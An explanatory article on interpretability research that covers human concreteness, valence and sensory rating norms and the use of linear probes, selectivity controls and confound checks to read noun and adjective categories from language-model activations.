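# How language model activations encode concrete and abstract nouns, and emotive and physical adjectives

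## Words, human ratings and activations

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that predicts words. It computes a series of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for every word in a text, called the word's activations or hidden states. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors contain, and some ask whether they reflect distinctions of meaning that people make easily, such as whether a noun names something one can touch (*table*) or not (*justice*), and whether an adjective describes a physical property (*heavy*) or a feeling (*joyful*). Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate English words on scales of this kind, and researchers can compare the activations with those ratings.

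### One noun on its way through a model

Take *limestone* in the sentence "The builders faced the wall with limestone." Before the model proper does anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are single tokens. Rarer words often come out in pieces, and the cuts follow the statistics of spelling rather than meaning, so *limestone* might become *lim* and *estone* instead of *lime* and *stone*. (Tokenizers differ, and some keep the word whole.)

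Each token then gets a starting vector from a table that the model learned in training. This starting vector does not depend on the neighbouring words, so *lim* gets the same one in a geology textbook and in a poem.

Context comes in through the layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers of the same build, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from other tokens' vectors into a token's own vector. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. If h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling,

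h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is what attention adds in that layer and m(ℓ) what the feed-forward part adds. This running sum is the residual stream. The activation of a token at layer 10 is the state of the sum at that point, and at layer 11 it is a different vector because one more layer has added its share. It also differs from sentence to sentence, since attention has different neighbours to draw on.

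*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compared ten models, including BERT Large, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per vector. Counting the starting vector, Gemma therefore has 63 activations, or about 339,000 numbers, for each token in a sentence. Because the number of layers varies so much, comparisons between models give a layer's depth as a fraction, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

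BERT is an encoder model, in which attention runs both ways along the sentence. Gemma, like the models behind chatbots, is a decoder model, which generates text one token at a time. In training it learns to predict each token from the ones before, so a mask blocks attention to later tokens, which would reveal the answer. As a result, "Limestone dissolves in acid" and "Limestone was the name of his horse" produce the same activations on the first word at every layer, because the words that distinguish the sentences come later. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, give the example "The chain of events led to his downfall", where a decoder's activation for *chain* cannot draw on the words that rule out a metal chain. To avoid this problem, they follow the sentence with a question about the word and use the activation of the last token, which can draw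 on all the earlier text.

When a word is split into several tokens, Tikhomirova and Wulff average their vectors. In a decoder, the first token's vector is computed without the tokens that follow it, so the vector for *lim* is the same whether the word is *limerick* or another word that starts with that token.

### Four categories on rated scales

Concrete nouns denote things the senses can perceive (*table*, *limestone*), and abstract nouns denote things they can't (*justice*, *theory*). Physical adjectives mainly describe a perceptible property (*round*, *heavy*), while emotive adjectives mainly convey a feeling or an evaluation (*joyful*, *dreadful*). Dictionaries don't label words this way. Researchers usually assign these labels by choosing cutoffs on a rating scale, and the cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary.

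The standard concreteness scale comes from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman's 2014 paper, *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, and runs from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The average ratings for *equality* (1.41), *religion* (1.71), *myth* (2.17), *atom* (3.34) and *lighter* (4.53) seem sensible, but *month* gets 4.20 and *dozen* 4.66, so a rule that counts every noun above 4 as concrete would include a unit of time and a number. Both words are extreme cases, among the twenty whose ratings are furthest above what an older set of norms would predict. Even without such cases, the scale has no natural cutoff, because many words fall between its two peaks, one abstract and one concrete. Brysbaert and colleagues acknowledge that these peaks may reflect two different properties rather than the two ends of one.

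Concreteness ratings are less reliable for separating physical adjectives from emotive ones than for separating concrete nouns from abstract ones. Adjectives for visible properties are rated as concrete, with *indigo* at 4.36 and *frozen* at 4.34 in Hugging Face's *English Words Concreteness Rating*, an online copy of the norms. But adjectives for sounds get low ratings. *Deafening* is rated 1.41, the same as *equality*, and *noisy* is rated 1.69, close to *loving* at 1.73. Concreteness alone would therefore group these sound adjectives with the emotive ones. Adjectives also cluster much more closely on this scale than nouns do. Distinguishing physical from emotive adjectives requires further ratings, for pleasantness and for each of the senses.

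### Where the ratings come from

Rating norms are published tables of average human ratings. Brysbaert and colleagues collected the concreteness norms from more than 4,000 people recruited online. They told raters that a person can explain a concrete word by pointing or demonstrating, such as by showing a couch to explain *couch*, but needs other words to explain an abstract word such as *justice*. Raters could also say they did not know a word, and the final table includes only words that at least 85% of raters knew.

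The instructions stressed all the senses, as well as actions, but this had little effect. The ratings rise with how strongly people see a thing (r = .45) or touch it (r = .41), are unrelated to taste, and fall slightly with how strongly people hear it (r = −.26), which explains the rating of *deafening*.

*Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) points out that raters also saw each word without a sentence or a part of speech. The part-of-speech labels came later, from a corpus of subtitles, and some are wrong. In the Hugging Face copy, for example, *hashish* is labelled an adjective. Studies that use these labels to select nouns or adjectives inherit the errors.

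Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is, and arousal is how calm or excited the word makes people feel. One large set of norms covers both for nearly 14,000 words, more than a fifth of them adjectives. Its raters reported on a nine-point scale how they felt while reading each word. Very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. Valence and concreteness are practically unrelated, with Knupleš and colleagues finding a rank correlation of −0.01 across some 5,000 nouns. They took their valence scores from a different lexicon of more than 20,000 words, whose raters picked the highest and lowest words from small groups instead of giving each word a number.

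Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, measured sensory experience in much more detail. They asked people to rate the words from the concreteness list separately for six senses and for actions with five parts of the body. One of the six senses is interoception, the perception of sensations inside the body, which matters for emotive words because people report much stronger inner sensations for *fear* or *happiness* than for most concrete things. Rating each sense separately also solves the problem with sounds. In earlier ratings of this kind, for example, *deafening* scored the maximum of 5.00 for hearing.

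| Rated property | Words | Scale | Raters per word | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 37,058, plus 2,896 two-word expressions | 1–5 | about 25 | r = .92 with older norms |
| Valence | 13,915 | 1–9 | mostly 18–30 | .91 between halves of the raters |
| Arousal | 13,915 | 1–9 | mostly 18–30 | .69 between halves of the raters |
| Senses and actions (Lynott and colleagues) | 39,707 | 0–5 | 18–19 on average | .85 to .96 (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters) |

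The reliability figures come from different calculations, so it makes little sense to rank the norms by them. The figures for valence and arousal can be compared, though, and valence ratings are much more reliable. Noise in the ratings limits how well anything can predict them, so if a model's activations predict arousal worse than valence, part of the reason may be that the arousal ratings are noisier.

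### What an average can hide

A concreteness rating is the mean of about 25 whole numbers, and quite different sets of numbers have the same mean. Knupleš and colleagues went back to the individual answers for nouns in the middle of the scale. For three of their examples, the shares of raters who chose each number look like this (the means and standard deviations follow from the shares):

| Noun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
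|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *definition* | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| *discussion* | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| *hour* | 23% | 7% | 23% | 30% | 17% | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Nearly half the raters put *discussion* in the middle of the scale from abstract to concrete. Hardly any put *definition* there; a third rated it fully abstract and a third fully concrete.

Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, argues that this kind of disagreement is the norm. He plotted the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for 14,592 nouns and found that only a handful had a mean near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Some of the disagreement probably arises because raters have different senses of a word in mind. *Deed*, for example, can mean a document or an act, and a rater who sees it without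 context has to pick one.

Raters also disagree about words whose average ratings are far from the middle of the scale. If all ratings of a word lie between 1 and 3 and average 2, their standard deviation cannot exceed 1. So if a word has a mean of 2 and a larger standard deviation, some raters must have answered 4 or 5. Pollock found that the "abstract" words in a series of psychological experiments were largely words that raters disagreed on, while the concrete words were mostly ones they agreed on. Those experiments may therefore have compared clear words with contested ones. Similarly, a rule that separates a language model's activations for *table* from those for *deed* might be responding to ambiguity.

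Taylor disputes this diagnosis in *How to (Better) Norm Word Ratings*, a 2024 conference talk. He argues that the answers on such a scale have an order but no fixed distance between them, and that simulations produce the suspicious pattern simply because people compute means and standard deviations as if the steps were equal. He recommends a statistical model for ordered answers. Munoz-Rubke, Kafadar and James (2017), in *A new statistical model for analyzing rating scale data*, likewise warn that outliers can distort a mean rating, and that means can make words appear to differ when they may not. Taylor's argument may well save the idea of a continuum from abstract to concrete, but raters still disagreed about *definition*.

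There is also some evidence that mid-scale nouns really are intermediate. Knupleš and colleagues trained a classifier on other properties of the words, such as sensory strength, emotion, frequency and the variety of associations they prompt. It distinguished mid-scale nouns from the most concrete ones with 93% accuracy and from the most abstract ones with 75%, against a chance level of 50%. Mid-scale nouns therefore have their own profile, closer to that of the most abstract nouns. Knupleš and colleagues advise dropping these words or treating them separately. Ghosh and Jiang drop them when looking for a direction of concreteness in activations, keeping only nouns rated at least 4 or at most 2. This gives cleaner labels, but the results describe the two ends of the scale, and the categories will look further apart than they are in the vocabulary as a whole.

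### Present, recoverable, used

Saying that a model "encodes" concreteness can mean that its activations contain the information, that a linear rule can recover the information from them, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A rating is present in an activation if some rule, however complicated, leads from the activation to the rating. This is a weak requirement, because if the activation identifies the word, the rule can be to look up the word's rating in the published norms. The spelling of *limestone* contains its concreteness rating in the same sense.

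Linear recoverability is a stricter condition. The rule must be a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with the same weights for every word, and it must work on words that weren't used to choose the weights. This rules out a lookup table. A linear rule works only if concrete words, including new ones, differ from abstract words in a consistent direction. Tikhomirova and Wulff use only linear rules because a more flexible method can reconstruct information that the activation does not explicitly hold. They also warn that a linear rule may rely on another property that correlates with the target. Even if a rule succeeds without relying on such a property, that doesn't show that any later layer uses the information.

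To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they do this by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ghosh and Jiang report that steering along their concreteness direction makes a model's rewrites of a sentence more literal or more figurative. This is much better evidence of use than any prediction score, but it isn't conclusive. Steering can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text, and a model that responds to it may not depend on that direction when it isn't being steered.

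Models' behaviour also shows that they can have information available and make little use of it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list whatever properties came to mind for abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into types. No model's mix of types correlated with people's at more than 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. To find out why, the researchers had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, touch and social content. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. So a model can rate a word's emotional content quite well on request, even though that content shapes its free answers far less than it shapes a person's. A linear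 rule could predict emotion ratings very well from the same models' activations without revealing this difference.

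## How a word category is read from activations

Researchers usually test whether a property is linearly recoverable by training a linear probe, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's.

### From a word list to a score at every layer

Researchers first choose which words to test. Some predict the words' ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff, for instance, took 9,966 words with data on 58 properties and drew 4,000 at random for each run. Others sort words into groups. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) compares the most abstract words with the most concrete ones, then makes three harder comparisons between words with closer ratings, at the abstract end, the middle and the concrete end of the scale. A probe can do well on the first comparison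 and still be poor at ranking words that are all fairly concrete.

The next choice is what text to put around the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff tried the word alone, in a fixed question ("What is the meaning of the word …?"), and in 50 random sentences from a web corpus, averaging the activations across the sentences. This choice affects both the scores and the layers at which they peak.

Researchers must also choose how to read a word that is split into several tokens. Tikhomirova and Wulff average the activations of all the tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models for the dictionary and grammatical forms of words, uses only the last token.

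Each word now has a vector and a label. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers divide 4,000 words into five groups of 800, fit the probe on four groups, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every group has been the test set once. Tikhomirova and Wulff did this ten times and averaged the 50 scores. They repeated the procedure for every property, extraction method and layer. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 63 activations per token, that comes to about 548,000 scores.

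A probe must be tested on words it wasn't trained on, because activations have so many dimensions that it can score perfectly on its training words even if their categories are random. In a space of n dimensions, a linear rule can divide n + 1 points into any two groups, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. BERT Large has 1,024 numbers per activation, so a linear probe could perfectly separate 1,025 words sorted by coin toss.

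### Three linear rules

A logistic probe predicts the probability that a word belongs to a category:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. The function σ then converts w·h + b to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probabilities.

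For ratings, researchers mostly use ridge regression. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the rating of word i (the constant drops out if ratings and activations are centred on zero). The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution has a closed form, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, in which X holds one activation per row and I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, Gemma's 5,376 weights could fit 3,200 training words exactly, in infinitely many ways, and most of those solutions would do badly on new words. Researchers choose λ within the training words, so that the test words play no part in the choice.

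The usual score for a ridge probe is R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where yᵢ is a word's rating, ŷᵢ is the predicted rating, and ȳ is the average rating. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that always predicts the average. It can be negative on new words, when the probe predicts their ratings worse than that rule does.

The third method needs almost no fitting. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation of one category minus the average of the other:

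d = μ(concrete) − μ(abstract)

To score a word, researchers project its activation h onto this direction d by computing s = h·d. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) first subtracts the average training activation from h and scales d to length 1, which changes the scores but not the order of the words. It also compares this score with a logistic probe that can weight all 1,024 numbers in the activation. If the two do equally well, one direction is enough to describe the separation, at least for that model and dataset.

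### An example with four nouns

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two concrete nouns are at (3,1) and (2,2), and two abstract nouns are at (0,1) and (1,0). The concrete average is (2.5, 1.5) and the abstract average is (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is (2,1). The projection of (3,1) onto this difference is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. The same calculation gives 6 for (2,2), 1 for (0,1) and 2 for (1,0).

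To measure how well these scores separate the categories, researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of concrete–abstract pairs in which the concrete noun has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½·1(sᵢ = sⱼ)]

The sums run over the n₁ concrete nouns i and the n₀ abstract nouns j, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, the concrete noun scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1. A third abstract noun at (3, 0.5) would score 6.5 on the same direction, higher than one of the concrete nouns. The concrete noun would then score higher in five of six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Chance level is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cutoff between the categories.

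A logistic probe with a very small penalty finds a different direction for the same four nouns, close to (1,1). Projecting onto (1,1) gives 4 for both concrete nouns and 1 for both abstract nouns. This separates the categories more cleanly than the difference of means because it removes the variation within each category, which the difference of means doesn't take into account. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that the difference of means matches linear discriminant analysis, the standard statistical method for separating two groups, only if the variation within categories is the same in every direction.

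*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, meaning the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. It calls the difference of means a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and argues for using the pattern to specify a concept. The difference of means may also be more reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed both directions on separate halves of the data and measured how well the halves agreed. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe weights, though the comparison used one fixed penalty for the probes, and a different one might change the gap. So probes are better for measuring how separable two categories are, but the difference of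 means is probably safer for locating the distinction between them.

Neither method shows which property separates the two lists. Suppose the two concrete nouns are the common words *table* and *dog*, and the abstract ones are the rare words *probity* and *lassitude*. Suppose also that the first number in each activation reflects how common the word is, and that neither number has anything to do with concreteness. The four points can still be where they were, with the same direction, the same projections and an AUROC of 1. Testing new words would give the same result if the concrete nouns were again common and the abstract ones rare. A rare concrete noun and a common abstract one would expose the problem. If *sextant* lands at (0,1) and *idea* at (3,1), they score 1 and 7, so the abstract noun wrongly scores higher than the concrete one.

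### Selectivity and its limits

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar and meaning are no help with this control task. Selectivity is then

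selectivity = score on the true labels − score on the control labels

They applied this to probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the true labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

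Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there.

Tikhomirova and Wulff apply the idea to ratings by shuffling them among the words and subtracting one R² from the other:

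R²(selectivity) = R²(true ratings) − R²(shuffled ratings)

Selectivity can be higher than the raw R² because the shuffled R² is usually negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the score. For example, a raw R² of 0.60 and a shuffled R² of −0.05 give a selectivity of 0.65. The shuffled R² is usually negative because a probe trained on shuffled ratings still finds weights that happen to suit its training words. On new words, those weights shift the predictions at random, so the errors are usually larger than if the probe had always predicted the average. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiments, shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. One model's best layers reached an average selectivity of 0.75 with a raw R² of 0.59.

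Two layers with the same raw R² of 0.60 would have selectivities of 0.65 and 0.75 if their shuffled scores were −0.05 and −0.15. The second would look better only because its control probe did worse, and its probe would still explain 60% of the variation in the ratings, not 75%. It therefore makes sense to report raw R² alongside selectivity. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a measure for numerical targets that is easier to read, 1 − (probe error / control error), which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control.

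A control score measures different things depending on how the researchers split the data. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, most test words also occurred in training, so a high control score revealed memorization. If all the test words are new, memorized labels don't help, and the control only measures how much noise the probe has fitted. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect four concepts, including ambition and envy, in short texts. When they randomized the training labels, accuracy on the correctly labelled test texts fell to about 50%. They take this as a sign that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But random training labels would bring any probe down to about 50% on such a test, however flexible it was, so this control can't show whether the probes were learning the concepts.

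Shuffling doesn't detect a frequency difference either, because it breaks the label's link to frequency as well as its link to meaning. In the four-noun example, true labels would give an AUROC of 1 and random labels about 0.5 on average, even though the direction has nothing to do with concreteness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

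Shuffling labels only among similar items can help rule out a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would be useful when copied elsewhere. Activations from early steps were useful more often than those from late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the step. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 probes still scored higher with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. A similar test for noun concreteness would shuffle the ratings only among words of similar frequency.

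### The same word in training and test

Concreteness norms give a noun one rating, whatever sentence it appears in. If *chain* occurs in three sentences, and a random split puts two in the training set and one in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising *chain*. Probes can recognise words easily. Li and Subramani found that linear probes identified a word's dictionary form from the first layers with 80% to 100% accuracy but almost no selectivity, and they interpret this as pure memorization.

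Ghosh and Jiang probed 25,000 sentences containing 15,853 different nouns, so a random split by sentence would put some nouns in both the training and test sets. When they left out the sentence and asked only about the noun, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.98. In that setting, a repeated noun produces the same activation each time, so a split by sentence would put exact copies of training items in the test set. The correlation is also higher than the 0.92 between the ratings and an older set of norms, which is another strong reason to split by noun.

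The remedy is to keep all of a word's sentences, and those of its other forms, such as *chains*, on the same side of the split. Tikhomirova and Wulff's procedure automatically keeps a word's own sentences together, because each word has only one vector.

### Word lists that differ in other ways

Word frequency can account for much of an apparent effect of concreteness. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an association that shrank by about 40%, from −0.252 to −0.146, after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the constituent words. Controlling for length or part of speech reduced it less, to −0.181 and −0.196 respectively.

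Researchers can control for word frequency in a probing study by matching the lists, so that each common concrete noun has an equally common abstract partner, or by computing the score separately within bands of frequency. They can also train a classifier on surface features alone and use its score, instead of chance, as the baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses this kind of baseline to study how models deal with conflicting instructions. Its best activation probe scored 0.97, and the relevant gain was the 17 points over what surface features could explain. Even careful matching misses properties that researchers didn't think to match. Frequency, for example, is correlated with familiarity and the age at which people learn a word.

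Part of speech matters most when a study includes all kinds of words. Ghosh and Jiang give average concreteness ratings of 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives. These averages, together with the spread within each group and the number of words, imply that a rule based on part of speech alone would explain about 18% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.18), even though it could not distinguish two nouns such as *table* and *justice*. Tikhomirova and Wulff's word set is 52% nouns, 22% verbs and 19% adjectives, so part of speech could account for some of the success of their concreteness probes. The simplest solution is to study one part of speech at a time, as Ghosh and Jiang do with nouns, after checking the labels for errors.

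Word length also correlates with concreteness. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which studies vision models, therefore selected 500 abstract and 500 concrete words with the same distribution of lengths. For a language model, the number and identity of the tokens matter more than the number of letters. Many abstract English nouns end in *-ness* or *-ity*. If a tokenizer splits *fairness* into *fair* and *ness*, a probe that reads the activation at the last token can classify the word by its suffix. Averaging the activations across tokens only partly solves this, since the average still includes the suffix's activation.

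Researchers can restrict the lists to single-token words, which excludes most rare words, or match the number of tokens and check that the result also holds for words whose endings don't reveal their category. Probing the starting vectors, before any layer has added context, also helps. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that the average of the starting vectors in a text was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy. A high score at a later layer is much less impressive if the starting vectors score nearly as well.

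### Text that gives away the label

The other words in a template sentence can affect what a probe detects, especially when the target word is an adjective. Emotive adjectives naturally go in sentences like "She felt joyful", and physical ones in sentences like "The stone was heavy". In a decoder, attention can carry information from *felt* into the activation at *joyful*, so a probe on that activation may be detecting the verb.

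Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to avoid this by generating their texts in pairs. Both texts in a pair imitate the structure of the same sentence from an old book, but only one expresses the concept. In a pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. They kept only pairs in which a separate classifier gave the two texts opposite labels. They checked that the structures matched only by reading samples, and they acknowledge that subtler clues may remain.

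With single words, researchers can do better by putting every adjective into the same sentences, such as "The word was …", and testing the probe on sentences it was not trained on. In a decoder, the activation of the token just before the adjective can't depend on the adjective, so if a probe can predict the category from that activation, the template reveals the category.

A prompt can also ask about the category directly. After each sentence, Ghosh and Jiang ask the model how concrete the word is on a scale from 1 to 5, and they read the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. Their probe may therefore be reading a rating that the model computed because the prompt asked for one. The probe's predictions correlated with human ratings better than the models' written answers did (0.82 to 0.92 against 0.58 to 0.66, with the sentence included), so the activation contains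 more than the written answer. These results are evidence that the model can work out concreteness when asked, but they don't show that the same information is present when the model reads a sentence without being asked for a rating.

The correlation also depends on the prompt's wording. It was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word in the prompt and about 0.80 when more words followed it. Ghosh and Jiang chose the wording with the highest correlation. Choosing the best of several prompts (or the best of 63 layers) by the same score one reports inflates the result. Researchers can avoid this by making the choice on one set of words and reporting the score on another. To find out what a model represents without being asked, they can use a neutral question, such as Tikhomirova and Wulff's question about the word's meaning, or ordinary text with no question.

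### Probes that compute the category themselves

Ghosh and Jiang's rating probe is a neural network with three hidden layers, which may be flexible enough to work out concreteness from other information. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the network has about 2.3 million weights, while a linear probe would have 4,096. The network's high correlations show that concreteness can be predicted from the activations, but not that it is *linearly* recoverable. The relevant evidence for that is the difference-of-means direction that Ghosh and Jiang compute separately.

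One remedy is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compare them. Li and Subramani call the nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's the linear separability gap. A large positive gap means that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The gap can also be negative, because a more flexible probe isn't always more accurate, especially with thousands of categories and few examples of each. When identifying dictionary forms, their nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were often less accurate than the linear ones, by 0.2 to 0.5 in some models.

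Another remedy is to make the probe smaller. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this by compressing the activations before fitting their linear probes. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition reached 74% accuracy with 20 weights, 80% with 80 weights, and 91% with all 4,096. Because a very small probe can read much of the information, it is less likely that the probe is learning the category itself instead of finding it in the activations, although raising accuracy from 80% to 91% took a larger probe.

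Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses the same worry, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on its central assumption that only the probe itself can learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe got 74.48% of random part-of-speech tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, which would make it the worst probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations may make some random labels easier to learn, in which case the control score reflects the model as well as the probe. This is a reason to use selectivity in addition to small linear probes and strict splits by word, not instead of them.

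## Concrete and abstract nouns

Static word vectors, which researchers often used in the 2010s, can distinguish concrete nouns such as *table* from abstract ones such as *justice*. A static vector is a single list of numbers for a word, based on the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Like a transformer's starting vectors, it is the same in every sentence. In *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, Charbonnier and Wartena (2019) reasoned that concrete and abstract nouns occur near different words, since people *see* concrete things and call them *green* or *wet*. If so, static vectors should predict concreteness, and they do so well enough to be a demanding baseline for language models.

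### A baseline from static word vectors

Charbonnier and Wartena trained a regression model on nearly 33,000 words from Brysbaert and colleagues' norms. Besides the word's vector, the model could use its part of speech and the 200 most common word endings. These are the correlations between predicted and human ratings, for words outside the training set:

| Information about the word | Correlation |
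|---|---|
| Ending and part of speech | 0.604 |
| Vector | 0.905 |
| Vector and ending | 0.908 |
| Vector, ending and part of speech | 0.911 |

The ending (such as *-ness*) and the part of speech alone account for about 36% of the variation in the ratings (the square of 0.604), but they add almost nothing once the model has the vector.

The method also works for nouns alone. For 925 nouns from a set of norms published in 1968, predicted ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.902, nearly as high as the 0.936 correlation between Brysbaert and colleagues' ratings and the same norms. Charbonnier and Wartena also tested 200 clearly concrete and 200 clearly abstract nouns. The concrete noun had the higher predicted rating in 99% of concrete-abstract pairs (an AUROC of 0.990). The choice of vectors doesn't matter much. *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors*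 (2024) compared fourteen kinds on three sets of ratings and found high correlations for most.

Charbonnier and Wartena's regression could fit curved relationships, so their results show that concreteness can be predicted from static vectors, but not that it can be recovered linearly. Still, if these vectors get 99% of the easy pairs right without any context, a high score on the same contrast is little evidence of what a language model's layers contribute, and harder comparisons are more informative.

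### Extremes and finer distinctions

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* tests such comparisons in several sizes of two openly available model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The researchers trained linear probes on each layer's activations. They used one balanced dataset for the two extremes and one for each of the three finer boundaries.

Probes separated the most concrete and most abstract words with high accuracy from the shallow layers on, as the results with static vectors suggested they would. Finer comparisons were harder. Among these, probes were consistently best at telling fairly abstract words from fairly concrete ones, worse at telling very concrete words from slightly less concrete ones, and worst at telling very abstract words from slightly less abstract ones.

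High accuracy on the extremes is compatible with much lower accuracy on the finer comparisons, even if the probe is equally good everywhere on the scale. Suppose its predicted ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. (That is roughly what a correlation of 0.91 implies if the ratings themselves have a standard deviation of 1.) Suppose also that all the words in one group have the same rating, that all the words in the other group have a rating g points higher, and that the cutoff is halfway between. The share of words the probe classifies correctly is then

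accuracy = Φ(g / 0.8)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups 3 points apart, the accuracy is 99.99%. It falls to 89% for groups 1 point apart and to 73% for groups half a point apart.

Across the models, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. By contrast, the single direction that Ghosh and Jiang tested on uses of nouns in sentences continues to separate those uses through to the final layer.

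### Why the ends of the scale are harder

The order of the three finer comparisons could come from the datasets instead of the models. By the formula above, a boundary is easier if the groups it separates are further apart, and ratings are not spread evenly over the scale. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, used a pool of nouns in which the 500 most concrete have ratings between 4.85 and 5.00, while the 500 most abstract range from 1.07 to 1.96. If researchers formed groups of equal size from such a pool, neighbouring groups at the concrete end would be very close together. The boundary there should then be the hardest, but in the probing results the hardest boundary was at the abstract end.

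Cutting the scale at equal intervals would instead put the average ratings of the two most abstract groups closer together than those of the two most concrete groups. About half of the 500 most abstract nouns have ratings between 1.77 and 1.96, so a group rated from 1 to 2 would have an average close to 2. The most concrete nouns have ratings near the top of the scale, which would put their group's average further from its neighbour's. This would make the abstract end harder for the probes to separate than the concrete end, which matches the results, but it wouldn't explain why the mid-range boundary was easier than both. A fair test would use groups whose average ratings differ by the same amount at all three boundaries.

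Disagreement among raters is a poor explanation because it predicts nearly the opposite order. Raters disagree most about words in the middle of the scale, which makes the average ratings of those words less certain. For example, the ratings of *definition* have a standard deviation of 1.7. With 25 raters, the standard error of the mean is 1.7/√25 = 0.34 points, compared with about 0.1 if all raters were within half a point or so of each other. Another group of raters could easily put the word on the other side of a nearby boundary. Mid-range labels should therefore be the noisiest, and the mid-range probe the least accurate.

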